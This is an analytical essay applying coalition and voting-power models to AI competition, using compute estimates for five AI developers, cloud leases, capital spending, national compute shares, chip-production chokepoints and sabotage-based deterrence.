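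As the number of actors grows, voting weights can also represent a smaller share of the games in which actors can be ranked (complete games). By Kurz's counts, every complete game with up to five actors is weighted. With six actors, 1,111 of the 1,171 complete games are weighted. With eight, about 2.7 million of 16.2 million are weighted, and with nine, only one in 286 is. Most of these games don't resemble any contest people would think of, so the fractions are not the probabilities that a real contest is weighted. But they suggest that being able to rank nine AI companies is weak evidence that one number per company can represent their power.

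### Compute and researchers

Whether real AI rivalry looks like the five-actor example depends on how easily one resource can replace another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, a developer that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ percent. The two resources are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At σ = 0 they are perfect complements, and extra researchers are useless without extra compute.

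A standard formula gives the research strength F of an actor with K units of compute and L units of researchers. If both count equally, it is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

In a hypothetical case, four labs want to catch a leader that has 7 units each of compute and researchers, and so a strength of 7. Labs 1 and 2 each have 9 units of compute and 1 of researchers, and labs 3 and 4 each have 1 unit of compute and 9 of researchers. Two labs of different kinds together have 10 units of each resource, so their strength is 10 at any elasticity of substitution σ. Two labs of the same kind together have 18 units of one resource and 2 of the other, so their strength depends on σ.

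| Elasticity σ | Strength of two labs of the same kind | Do they catch the leader? |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 10 | Yes |
| 2.58 | 8.5 | Yes |
| 1 | 6 | No |
| 0.61 | 4.2 | No |
| 0 | 2 | No |

With an elasticity of 2.58, any two labs can catch the leader, and giving each lab a voting weight of 1 describes the contest exactly. With an elasticity of 1 or less, only mixed pairs can catch the leader. Two winning pairs, labs 1 and 3 and labs 2 and 4, can then swap members and become two losing pairs, so no set of voting weights can describe the contest. For these holdings, the switch happens at an elasticity of about 1.35.

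In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research compute and staff, to learn whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips. They used 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared each company's ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. As compute became cheaper, companies bought so much more of it that the estimate was 2.58, which makes compute and staff strong substitutes.

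Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. Researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those models keep growing. So the second version counts how many experiments of that size a company can afford, rather than its total compute. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative elasticities, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means near-perfect complements. The same 27 observations therefore support both answers, depending on which assumption is used.

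The version with large experiments fits the intuition of many researchers, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments, one of the two inputs whose effect they wanted to measure, never changed. They warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

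A later paper that Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), calls the results inconclusive. It cites an estimate that OpenAI spent 90 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one, while Whitfill and Wu's ratio of experiments to training was one to three. The definitions differ, and a wrong ratio would not bias their estimates if it stayed constant, but such a large disagreement gives little confidence that it did.

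Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, assumes an elasticity of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The assumption comes from an earlier model of AI automation, and similar models rely on evidence about capital and labour in the whole economy. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes a similar argument from Epoch AI, that there was no good estimate for AI research but inputs often complement each other elsewhere in the economy. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds a more specific reason to expect complements. Much of the measured progress in software may come from a few innovations that help mainly at large scale, so researchers without much compute could not benefit from them.

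Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers could get better evidence by giving research teams random amounts of staff and compute and comparing their progress. This is expensive, so developers could vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Treating compute and researchers as complements seems the safer assumption, at least for the next year or two. A lab can design experiments more carefully when chips are scarce, but it still needs chips to run them. A single number can still work if all actors hold compute and researchers in the same proportion, because a coalition's strength is then exactly the sum of its members' strengths, whatever the elasticity of substitution. One number may therefore work tolerably for a few large American developers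 that have plenty of both, but it is much harder to defend when one of the actors is a country with many researchers and few chips.

AI could also make compute and researchers more interchangeable, because an AI system that can do a researcher's job turns compute into research labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. In Tadepalli's model, AI systems can do only some research tasks, so people remain a bottleneck for the rest. But once AI can do a large enough share of tasks, research capacity equals the number of human researchers plus the number of researchers the AI systems are equivalent to. The share needed is half if AI systems supply as much labour as people do, and nine-tenths if they supply nine times as much.

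Past that point, a modeller could add chips and people together in a natural unit, the researcher-equivalent. But Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out the compute they need for experiments. A coalition could have millions of AI researchers and still lack enough chips to test their ideas.

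## Blocking coalitions among five AI companies

A single number per actor should work best for the large American developers, since they all have plenty of chips and researchers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides this number for five of them by estimating the compute each was using in December 2025 for research, training and serving customers. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the rated 8-bit operations per second of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI based the estimates mostly on power capacity, financial filings and its own analysis of data centres, and gave each a range that should contain the true value nine times out of ten.

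| Company | Median estimate (millions) | 90% interval (millions) | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.251–2.185 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.008–2.549 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 0.842–1.717 | 19% |
| Meta | 0.996 | 0.606–1.638 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 0.551–0.700 | 10% |

The figures for DeepMind and Meta cover only the parent companies' AI labs and leave out chips used to select advertisements or serve outside customers. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts SpaceXAI's figure slightly higher, at 0.635 million, but the same coalitions win with either figure.

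### Coalitions at the median estimates

The five companies used 6.127 million units in total, so a coalition needs more than 3.06 million to win. There are seven minimal winning coalitions.

| Minimal winning coalition | Its compute (millions) | Everyone else's (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, DeepMind | 3.33 | 2.80 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | 3.93 | 2.20 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI | 3.55 | 2.58 |
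| OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI | 3.35 | 2.77 |
| DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta | 3.77 | 2.36 |
| DeepMind, Anthropic, SpaceXAI | 3.39 | 2.74 |
| DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | 3.19 | 2.93 |

OpenAI and DeepMind can win together, and either can win with any two of the other three. All five companies are therefore essential, meaning that each can turn some losing coalition into a winning one. Anthropic has almost twice as much compute as SpaceXAI, but the two are interchangeable in these coalitions. Voting weights of 2 for OpenAI and DeepMind and 1 for each of the others, with a quota of 4, produce the same winning coalitions. On the Penrose–Banzhaf index, OpenAI and DeepMind each have 29 percent of the influence, and the others each have 14 percent.

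No coalition holds exactly half of the compute, so the blocking coalitions are the same as the winning ones. Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI together have 46 percent of the compute, but they can neither win nor block without one of the two leaders.

A small company could not save itself here by giving units to a larger one. OpenAI is 1.32 million units short of half, which is more than Anthropic, Meta or SpaceXAI has. If OpenAI and DeepMind threatened SpaceXAI, SpaceXAI would have to persuade one of them to ally with Anthropic or Meta.

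### Other values inside the intervals

The table below compares Epoch AI's medians with three other sets of values, all within its published intervals.

| | Medians | Smaller companies higher | DeepMind far ahead | Three leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.743 | 1.743 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| DeepMind | 1.583 | 1.583 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic | 1.190 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Meta | 0.996 | 1.25 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
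| SpaceXAI | 0.615 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Half of the total | 3.06 | 3.36 | 3.00 | 3.25 |
| Winners | OpenAI with DeepMind, or either with two others | Any three companies | DeepMind with any partner, or the other four together | Any two of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic |

When the smaller companies have more compute, OpenAI and DeepMind together have just under half of the total and lose their advantage. SpaceXAI then counts for as much as OpenAI, which has almost three times its compute. When DeepMind is far ahead, the coalitions are the same as in Niou and Ordeshook's example with holdings of 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40, and only all four other companies together can stop DeepMind. When three companies lead, Meta and SpaceXAI are inessential, although together they have a fifth of the compute.

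No company can win alone for any values within the intervals. Even if DeepMind were at the top of its range and every other company at the bottom, DeepMind would have 2.55 million units against the others' combined 3.25 million.

A much smaller error than those in these examples could change which coalitions win. If Anthropic used 1.5 million units and the other medians were right, OpenAI and Anthropic would have 3.24 million against 3.19 million for DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. OpenAI could then win with either DeepMind or Anthropic as its only partner, and DeepMind would no longer win with Meta and SpaceXAI.

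If the five errors were independent and had roughly bell-shaped distributions, there would be about a 75% chance that OpenAI and DeepMind together have a majority. The chance that the whole list of seven coalitions is correct would be less than 50%.

The errors are probably not independent, as Epoch AI warns in its notes on chip ownership. Two companies' intervals may overlap partly because nobody knows exactly how many Nvidia chips exist, and an error in that total would shift both companies' estimates in the same direction. Overlapping intervals therefore do not imply that the smaller company could plausibly be the larger one.

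Shared errors do little harm to a coalition model, because the same coalitions would win if all five figures were, say, 20 percent too high. The case with DeepMind at 2.5 million and OpenAI at 1.3 million requires errors in opposite directions, so it is less likely if the errors are shared. It remains possible because most of the uncertainty about DeepMind's figure is about how Google divides its chips internally. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind has between 32 and 67 percent of Google's working chips.

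Some errors would overstate one company's count and understate another's. Google rents chips to Anthropic, and DeepMind cannot use those chips at the same time. If 300,000 of the units counted as DeepMind's were running for Anthropic, the total would stay the same, but Anthropic would have 1.49 million and DeepMind 1.28 million. The two would then swap places in the list of coalitions, so OpenAI would win with Anthropic but not with DeepMind.

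The result also depends on which compute is counted for each company. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI probably leaves out the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic includes the equivalent compute at cloud companies, because Anthropic pays for it. Including the Microsoft compute could raise OpenAI's total by up to about a quarter. With that much added, OpenAI and Anthropic could win as a pair.

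The estimates are also a year old, and OpenAI and Anthropic together now have a majority if they have grown just 9 percent more than the other three. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026), Epoch AI expected both companies to roughly quadruple their compute during the year while the world's total tripled. If DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI only kept pace with the world, OpenAI can now form a majority with either DeepMind or Anthropic. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and finds it growing faster than OpenAI's.

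### Tenants and landlords

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic rented mainly from Amazon and Google in 2025. So a coalition that seems to win may depend on companies outside the five.

OpenAI and DeepMind lose their joint majority if OpenAI loses more than 525,000 units, or 30 percent of its compute. Any company that rents OpenAI more than that could end the majority by switching off those chips, even without giving them to anyone else.

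A cloud provider that competes with its customer can shift the balance more than one that doesn't, because each chip it takes back leaves one coalition and joins the other. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI have 3.55 million units together, against 2.58 million for DeepMind and Meta. If Google took 490,000 units back from Anthropic and gave them to DeepMind, DeepMind and Meta would have the larger total. Google would need to own about 41 percent of Anthropic's compute, which is possible but rather high, since Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's own chips made up about half of Anthropic's power capacity.

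A modeller could count a rented chip only in coalitions that include both the company renting it and the company that owns it. OpenAI and DeepMind would then have only DeepMind's 1.58 million units if none of the companies that OpenAI rents from joined them. Meta, SpaceXAI and Anthropic would have about 1.61 million without the companies that Anthropic rents from (ignoring the little that Meta and SpaceXAI rent). Neither side would have more than half of the total, so each could block the other but not win. The outcome would depend on the cloud companies, which are not among the five.

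SpaceX became a landlord of this kind in May 2026, when Anthropic agreed to rent all of its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 280,000 units in one place and about 300,000 in another. If the lease had applied to the December medians, this small difference would have mattered:

| | Colossus 1 at 280,000 units | Colossus 1 at 300,000 units |
|---|---|---|
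| Anthropic | 1.470 million | 1.490 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.335 million | 0.315 million |
| DeepMind and Anthropic together | 3.053 million, just under half | 3.073 million, just over half |
| Meta and SpaceXAI | Both essential | Both inessential |

With the larger figure, any two of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic form a winning coalition. The lease would have made both SpaceXAI and Meta unimportant, although Meta had no part in the deal. This did not happen, because SpaceX kept building. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI still had about 1.1 million units for itself in mid-2026.

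SpaceX can also take the chips back. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* reports payments of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but according to SpaceX's filing, either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* notes that a short term lets SpaceX reclaim the capacity if it is needed for SpaceX's own models. Musk also wrote that SpaceX may reclaim it if Anthropic's AI harms humanity, though Fortune (2026) found no such clause in the formal press release.

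A lease on these terms would work poorly as a gift in Niou and Ordeshook's sense, because an attacker that reached half with rented chips could drop below half 90 days later. It would then have something to gain from attacking again.

### Counting chips by owner

A modeller who doubts that companies control the chips they rent could credit every chip to its owner. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have almost no chips and be inessential. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch AI's estimates for the largest owners: about 5 million H100-equivalents for Google, just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. SpaceX had about 0.55 million in its two Colossus data centres at the end of 2025.

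The result depends on which owners are on the list.

| Actors | Half of the total (millions) | Minimal winning coalitions | Inessential |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five developers, with everything their parent companies own | 3.9 | Google alone | All the others |
| The five largest owners | 7.1 | Google with Microsoft, Amazon or Meta; those three together | Oracle |
| The five largest owners and SpaceX | 7.4 | Google with Microsoft or Amazon; Google and Meta with Oracle or SpaceX; Microsoft, Amazon and Meta; Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX | None |

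Google wins alone in the first row because the list leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, which own much of what OpenAI and Anthropic use. In the last row, SpaceX adds less than 4 percent of the total, but that makes Oracle essential because Google and Meta no longer have a majority between them. They need a third partner, and Oracle is large enough.

Even the longest list omits much of the world's compute. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google's 5 million units are about a quarter of the world's total. The five developers use a combined 6.1 million units, about 38 percent of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI thinks were in operation at the end of 2025. If "everyone outside" a winning coalition includes all other users, the five developers cannot win even together. A modeller can reasonably leave these users out, because thousands of companies with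 a few chips each are unlikely to act as one, but the majority rule alone does not justify leaving them out.

Chip ownership is not always clear. Epoch AI assigns chips to companies informally, and it credits some data centres to a technology company even though outside investors own part of them. Other data centres are collateral for loans, so a lender could take over a data centre whose owner was losing the contest.

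Tenants can become owners too. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Anthropic intends to set up its own data centres. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, breaks down the commitments in Anthropic's draft prospectus. They include $111 billion for Google's cloud service and $110 billion for Amazon's, but also more than $160 billion for Google-designed chips from the manufacturer Broadcom. If Anthropic takes ownership of those chips, a modeller who counts owners can no longer treat it as inessential by default.

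### Counting capital spending

Measuring power by capital spending gives another list. Suppose Amazon spends $220 billion in a year, Google's parent Alphabet $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $145 billion. Together they spend $740 billion, so a coalition needs more than $370 billion for a majority.

| Pair | Combined spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Alphabet | $425 billion | Wins |
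| Amazon and Microsoft | $390 billion | Wins |
| Alphabet and Microsoft | $375 billion | Wins |
| Amazon and Meta | $365 billion | Loses |
| Alphabet and Meta | $350 billion | Loses |
| Microsoft and Meta | $315 billion | Loses |

Any two of the first three companies form a winning coalition, so no coalition needs Meta to win, even though Meta accounts for a fifth of the spending. OpenAI and Anthropic are not included because the rent they pay does not count as capital spending.

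If Alphabet spent slightly less, Meta would again be essential to some winning coalitions. With Alphabet at $190 billion, it and Microsoft have $360 billion together, while Amazon and Meta have $365 billion. Amazon can then win with any one of the other three, and those three can win together without Amazon. If Alphabet spends exactly $195 billion, each pair has half of the total, so either can block but neither can win.

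Some capital spending also has nothing to do with AI. Epoch AI notes that a large minority of Amazon's capital spending goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. If that share were a quarter, excluding it would leave Amazon with $165 billion. Alphabet would then be the company that could win with any one partner, and Meta would again be essential.

### What companies could win

An obvious objection to all of these lists is that companies do not conquer one another. Unless a modeller defines winning, the lists only show which groups have more than half of some quantity, and therefore how concentrated it is. Without that definition, the theorem about survival does not apply, because nothing happens to the companies in the minority.

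Winning could mean setting a standard that the other companies have to follow, such as a common way for AI agents to exchange data. Compute is a poor measure of this, since customers and software developers decide which standard spreads. A majority isn't a natural threshold either, because a standard with a third of the market may become universal if ten other standards divide the rest.

Compute is a better measure of power over an agreement to slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for coordination on the pace of frontier development, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers measure, among other things, how they allocate their compute. But developers with 51 percent of the compute would gain little safety by slowing down if those with the other 49 percent raced ahead. Suppose an agreement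 works only if it covers four-fifths of the five companies' compute, or 4.90 million units using the median estimates. OpenAI and DeepMind would then both have to take part, along with at least two of the other three companies.

OpenAI or DeepMind could therefore block such an agreement alone, and so could any two of the others. None of these companies or pairs could put the agreement into effect, and neither could OpenAI and DeepMind together. A higher threshold lets some groups block agreements they could not pass, as the voting rules did at Intelsat. It also gives a small company more power to obstruct than to lead, which seems realistic for agreements of this kind.

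A group could also win by buying its rivals. SpaceX acquired xAI and later Cursor, another AI company, whose team now develops models with SpaceXAI's. A purchase depends more on money than on chips, but it also requires the consent of the target's shareholders and often of competition authorities. A buyer of Meta would get more than 2 million units of chips, whereas a buyer of Anthropic would mostly get leases, some of which the lessor could end within 90 days.

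Cutting a rival off from compute comes closest to conquest, and it does not take a majority. Carmi Levy, an analyst quoted by Network World, says that the largest cloud companies can influence the price, terms and availability of compute because customers have no other choice. SpaceX uses the least compute of the five developers, but it could end a lease that gives Anthropic hundreds of thousands of units. Meta has more compute than SpaceXAI at the December medians but rents none out, so it has no comparable way to hurt a rival. A model of this contest has to include who supplies whom and how quickly each tenant could find other chips.

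## Blocking coalitions among states

A government can tax, inspect or close the data centres on its territory, whoever owns them, so the compute a state hosts is a natural first measure of its power. According to Abecassis and colleagues, the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent, which leaves 5 percent for all other countries. The American and Chinese shares come from Epoch AI's count of large chip clusters in May 2025.

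Under the majority rule, the United States wins alone. Every other actor is inessential, and together they have 25 percent, half of what they would need to block. Treating the remaining countries as one actor already overstates their ability to act together, since they include Japan, India, Russia and the Gulf states.

The American majority may not last. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* adds up the clusters that companies and governments plan to have by 2030. Measured in units of a quintillion operations per second, the United States would have 40,867, the EU 2,603 and other countries 32,300. These figures exclude China, whose plans are too opaque, but it had at least 359 units in July 2025. If everyone else built what they have announced, China would need about 5,960 units, seventeen times that figure, to end the American majority. Many of the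 planned clusters will probably never run, and American companies would own some of the clusters abroad.

### How much more an attacker needs

The majority rule assumes that an attacker needs only slightly more than the defender has. Suppose instead that it needs more than *k* times as much. A coalition with a share *s* of the total faces at most 1 − *s*, so it can hold out if 1 − *s* is no more than *ks*. This means that it blocks if

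*s* ≥ 1/(1 + *k*).

With *k* = 1, this is the majority rule. With *k* = 3, the ratio in an old rule of thumb for land warfare, a quarter of the total is enough to block, and the other three actors together have exactly that share. The United States then needs any one of them as a partner, so all four actors are essential. The EU is in the same position as China, although it has only a third of China's compute. But if the American share were 76 percent instead of 75, the United States would win alone again.

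China can block alone only if *k* is at least 5.7. It can block with either the EU or the remaining countries if *k* is at least 4. The EU would need a *k* of at least 19 to block alone.

These thresholds change with the way analysts count compute:

| What is counted | US share | China's share | All others block together from | China blocks alone from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters, May 2025 | 75% | 15% | *k* = 3.0 | *k* = 5.7 |
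| Large clusters, July 2025 | 69% | 18% | *k* = 2.2 | *k* = 4.7 |
| Compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | 10% | *k* = 2.6 | *k* = 9.0 |

The second row uses the Federal Reserve figures, and the third uses Epoch AI's estimate from customs records, which Yam News reported in October 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker. Counting chips instead of operations would therefore lower the advantage that attackers need over China from 9 times to about 4.6 times.

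A US–Chinese coalition looks strong on any of these counts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one to stop the development of superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything), and judges that the two countries could bring all other developers into the agreement or suppress their work. Based on 2025 shares, the two countries have 90 percent of the compute, so the other developers could block the coalition only if suppressing them took at least nine times as much compute as they had. The paper's judgement seems sound as far as compute goes, provided the coalition can find the projects it wants to suppress.

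If attacking is easier than defending (*k* < 1), two opposed coalitions may each be able to overcome the other. The one that strikes first then wins, and a list of holdings cannot show which one that will be.

### Three small programmes against a large one

As in the example with four companies, diminishing returns matter only if allies keep separate programmes. Suppose a programme's power is its percentage of world compute raised to an exponent of 0.4, chosen only for illustration. The United States then scores 5.6, China 3.0, the EU 1.9, and the remaining countries, counted as one group, 1.9. The other three total 6.8, so together they can beat the United States, which now needs one of them as a partner.

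If those three merge their compute into one programme, it has 25 percent and scores only 3.6, so the United States again wins alone. On this scale, an alliance is stronger when its members keep their compute separate.

Adding separate scores together makes sense when teams are searching for software flaws, since each may find different ones, but not when they are racing to train the best model.

Even where efforts do add up, the United States can divide its compute too, and it already has several frontier developers. Three American programmes with 25 percent of the compute each would together score 10.9, compared with 6.8 for the others. The others lead because all American compute is counted as one programme, and their lead also disappears if the exponent is above about 0.48.

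The exponent also matters for the threshold. The United States has three times as much compute as the others combined, but at an exponent of 0.4 its programme is only 1.55 times as powerful as their pooled one. China could block alone if attackers needed twice its power. At that exponent, this is the same as needing 5.7 times its compute, though it sounds much easier. A modeller who borrows a ratio from military history has to decide whether it applies to compute or to the power that compute produces.

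### Vetoes over new chips

The Netherlands and Taiwan have almost no AI compute, but they host chokepoints in its production. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost every leading AI chip (Stanford HAI, 2026). American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of these chips.

Suppose that making new frontier chips takes the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United States. These three are then the only minimal winning coalition, and each of them can block alone. China, second in compute, is inessential. (The Netherlands is also part of the EU, so a modeller who lists it separately has to subtract its holdings from the EU's.)

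One number per state can still describe this contest if each of the three states has a weight of 1 and the quota is 3. One number per state would not be enough if production had two steps and each step needed one of two interchangeable states, as in the earlier example with two funders and two research groups.

A veto over new chips does not affect those already installed, and it lasts only until someone replaces the supplier. But installed chips quickly lose importance. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold per year since 2022. At that rate, chips not yet installed will make up 70 percent of all compute a year from now.

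China could not fill much of the gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 production, measured in compute, at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and projects about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. The larger doubt is whether the states with a veto would use it. Taiwan relies on the United States for its defence, and a Dutch government that stopped ASML's exports would hurt one of the country's largest companies.

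### An index with two sets of weights

An index that averages compute, capital and talent hides these vetoes, but the United States can still lose its majority under it. Brookings cites an estimate that private investment in AI in 2025 was nearly $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, though the Chinese figure excludes much state-directed funding. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers. The other shares of capital and talent in this table are assumptions, and China's share of capital is slightly higher than the private figures imply.

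| | United States | China | EU | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 75 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Capital | 80 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Talent, by place of training | 20 | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| Index with equal weights | 58 | 23 | 9 | 9 |
| Index with 60% on talent, 20% on each of the others | 43 | 34 | 12 | 12 |

The United States wins alone when the weights are equal. Once the weight on talent passes 48 percent, the United States needs a partner to win, and the other three states can beat it together.

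This result depends on counting researchers where they trained. Someone who studied in Beijing and works in California adds to China's score but helps an American company. Segal also notes that the United States attracts the world's most talented researchers. If 45 percent of them worked there, it would score 58 by place of work, even with the second set of weights. Place of work seems the better measure for a contest over the next few years, though place of training matters more if researchers might go home.

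### Blocking by sabotage

A state can also block a rival by sabotaging its AI projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence on this possibility and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They fear that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate all the others, perhaps even those with nuclear weapons. In their account, rivals could not trust that state's promise of restraint, so they would sabotage its project before it succeeded. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to start such a project.

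Sabotage could escalate in steps. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists cyberattacks and model poisoning and, at the extreme, destroying data centres or chip supply chains. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that frontier projects are easy targets because their data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, most developers have lax security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of chips for months or years.

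A blocking coalition's power comes from its members' ability to do damage, which has little to do with how much compute they have. Russia is inessential by every count of chips, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect that it might prefer a preventive war to watching a rival succeed. *AI Sovereignty* measures a nation's power partly by its computing capacity, but it also includes attacks that lower a rival's capacity without raising the attacker's. These attacks can target electricity, water, data and skilled staff as well as chips.

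Fortune (2026) reports that in March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks took the sites offline and disrupted banking and payments (Kahn, 2026). Iran also threatened OpenAI's planned Stargate site in the Emirates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. The attacks made the Gulf a riskier place to build, but they did not stop any frontier developer, because the developers' main sites were elsewhere.

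Suppose three states can each stop any AI project. A coalition then wins only if it includes all three, and any one of them can block alone. Of the eight possible coalitions of these states, counting the empty one, six can neither win nor be beaten. A state that cannot do damage is inessential, however many chips it has.

Real sabotage can fail, and the rivals' chances of success cannot simply be added together. If each of three rivals independently has a 60 percent chance of stopping a project, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or 94 percent. Similarly, if each has an independent 5 percent chance per year of mistaking a harmless project for a bid for dominance and attacking it, the chance of at least one unjustified attack in a year is 14 percent. More vetoes therefore make successful bids for dominance rarer and unjustified attacks more common.

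### Whether the threat would work

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold in AI Frontiers, is mainly about false alarms. The United States might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. States could also miss a real advance, because chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress in algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials although they had been watching Chinese AI for years. Arnold adds that progress could be too fast to detect in time and that many separate laboratories are hard to watch. Spying can also provoke a rival, especially since spies who monitor a project can steal from it.

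Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They want states to agree on ways to verify one another's activities and to discuss which activities would provoke an attack. Their clearest candidate for such a provocation is a fleet of AI systems that designs its successors without human help. David Abecassis (not the Adrien Abecassis of the Oxford blueprint) objects that this process might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, according to most projections, it would take months or years.

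This is a reasonable defence of talks and inspections, but much of Arnold's point still holds. Without verification, each state would have to act on the kind of evidence he considers unreliable, and verification needs the cooperation of a rival with something to hide. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI's July list had more than 60 very large sites, built or under construction, only three of them in China. Some of that gap reflects the American lead, but some may reflect Chinese sites that outsiders cannot see.

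In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) question whether the threat of sabotage gives a state a reason to stop its AI project. They argue that a state that continues and is sabotaged loses about as much as one that gives up its project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat still forces the state to spend money on protection, and that rivals can encourage safer methods by directing their threats at the riskiest ones.

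The objection is strong against deterrence but weaker against the claim that rivals can block a project, because they can carry out the sabotage even if the threat fails. They might not, since the attack has to succeed, probably more than once, and the victim may retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and doubt that retaliation would be reliable or that states could tell who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance, so it needs neither reliable retaliation nor a way to identify the attacker. That answers the comparison, but a saboteur still has to consider how the victim might respond.

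Better security would remove some of the vetoes. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only missile strikes would remain as a threat, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends almost the opposite, that the United States make its AI industry more resilient so that a rival would gain less from an attack.

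These two recommendations conflict only if rivals would still feel threatened. A state that cannot stop a resilient project may strike earlier and harder, unless it believes it can live with the result. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could lower the risk of preventive war by convincing its adversaries that it would not use AI to trample them. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes both mutual restraint and resilience. Restraint is hard to prove, though, and *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that experts differ widely on how likely preventive war is.

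### Can middle powers form a coalition?

Countries other than the United States and China, including those in the EU, have only 10 percent of the compute, so they cannot block by majority or by a threefold advantage. Proposals for them to work together therefore rely on other measures.

Abecassis and colleagues ask whether these countries' pooled resources would cover the cost of a frontier model. That cost is a fixed threshold, so the far greater resources of the United States do not affect whether a coalition can meet it. They project that the most expensive compute cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028, and put the EU's commitments to AI infrastructure at more than €20 billion. On these figures, a coalition of these countries could sustain a frontier programme, though none of them could alone.

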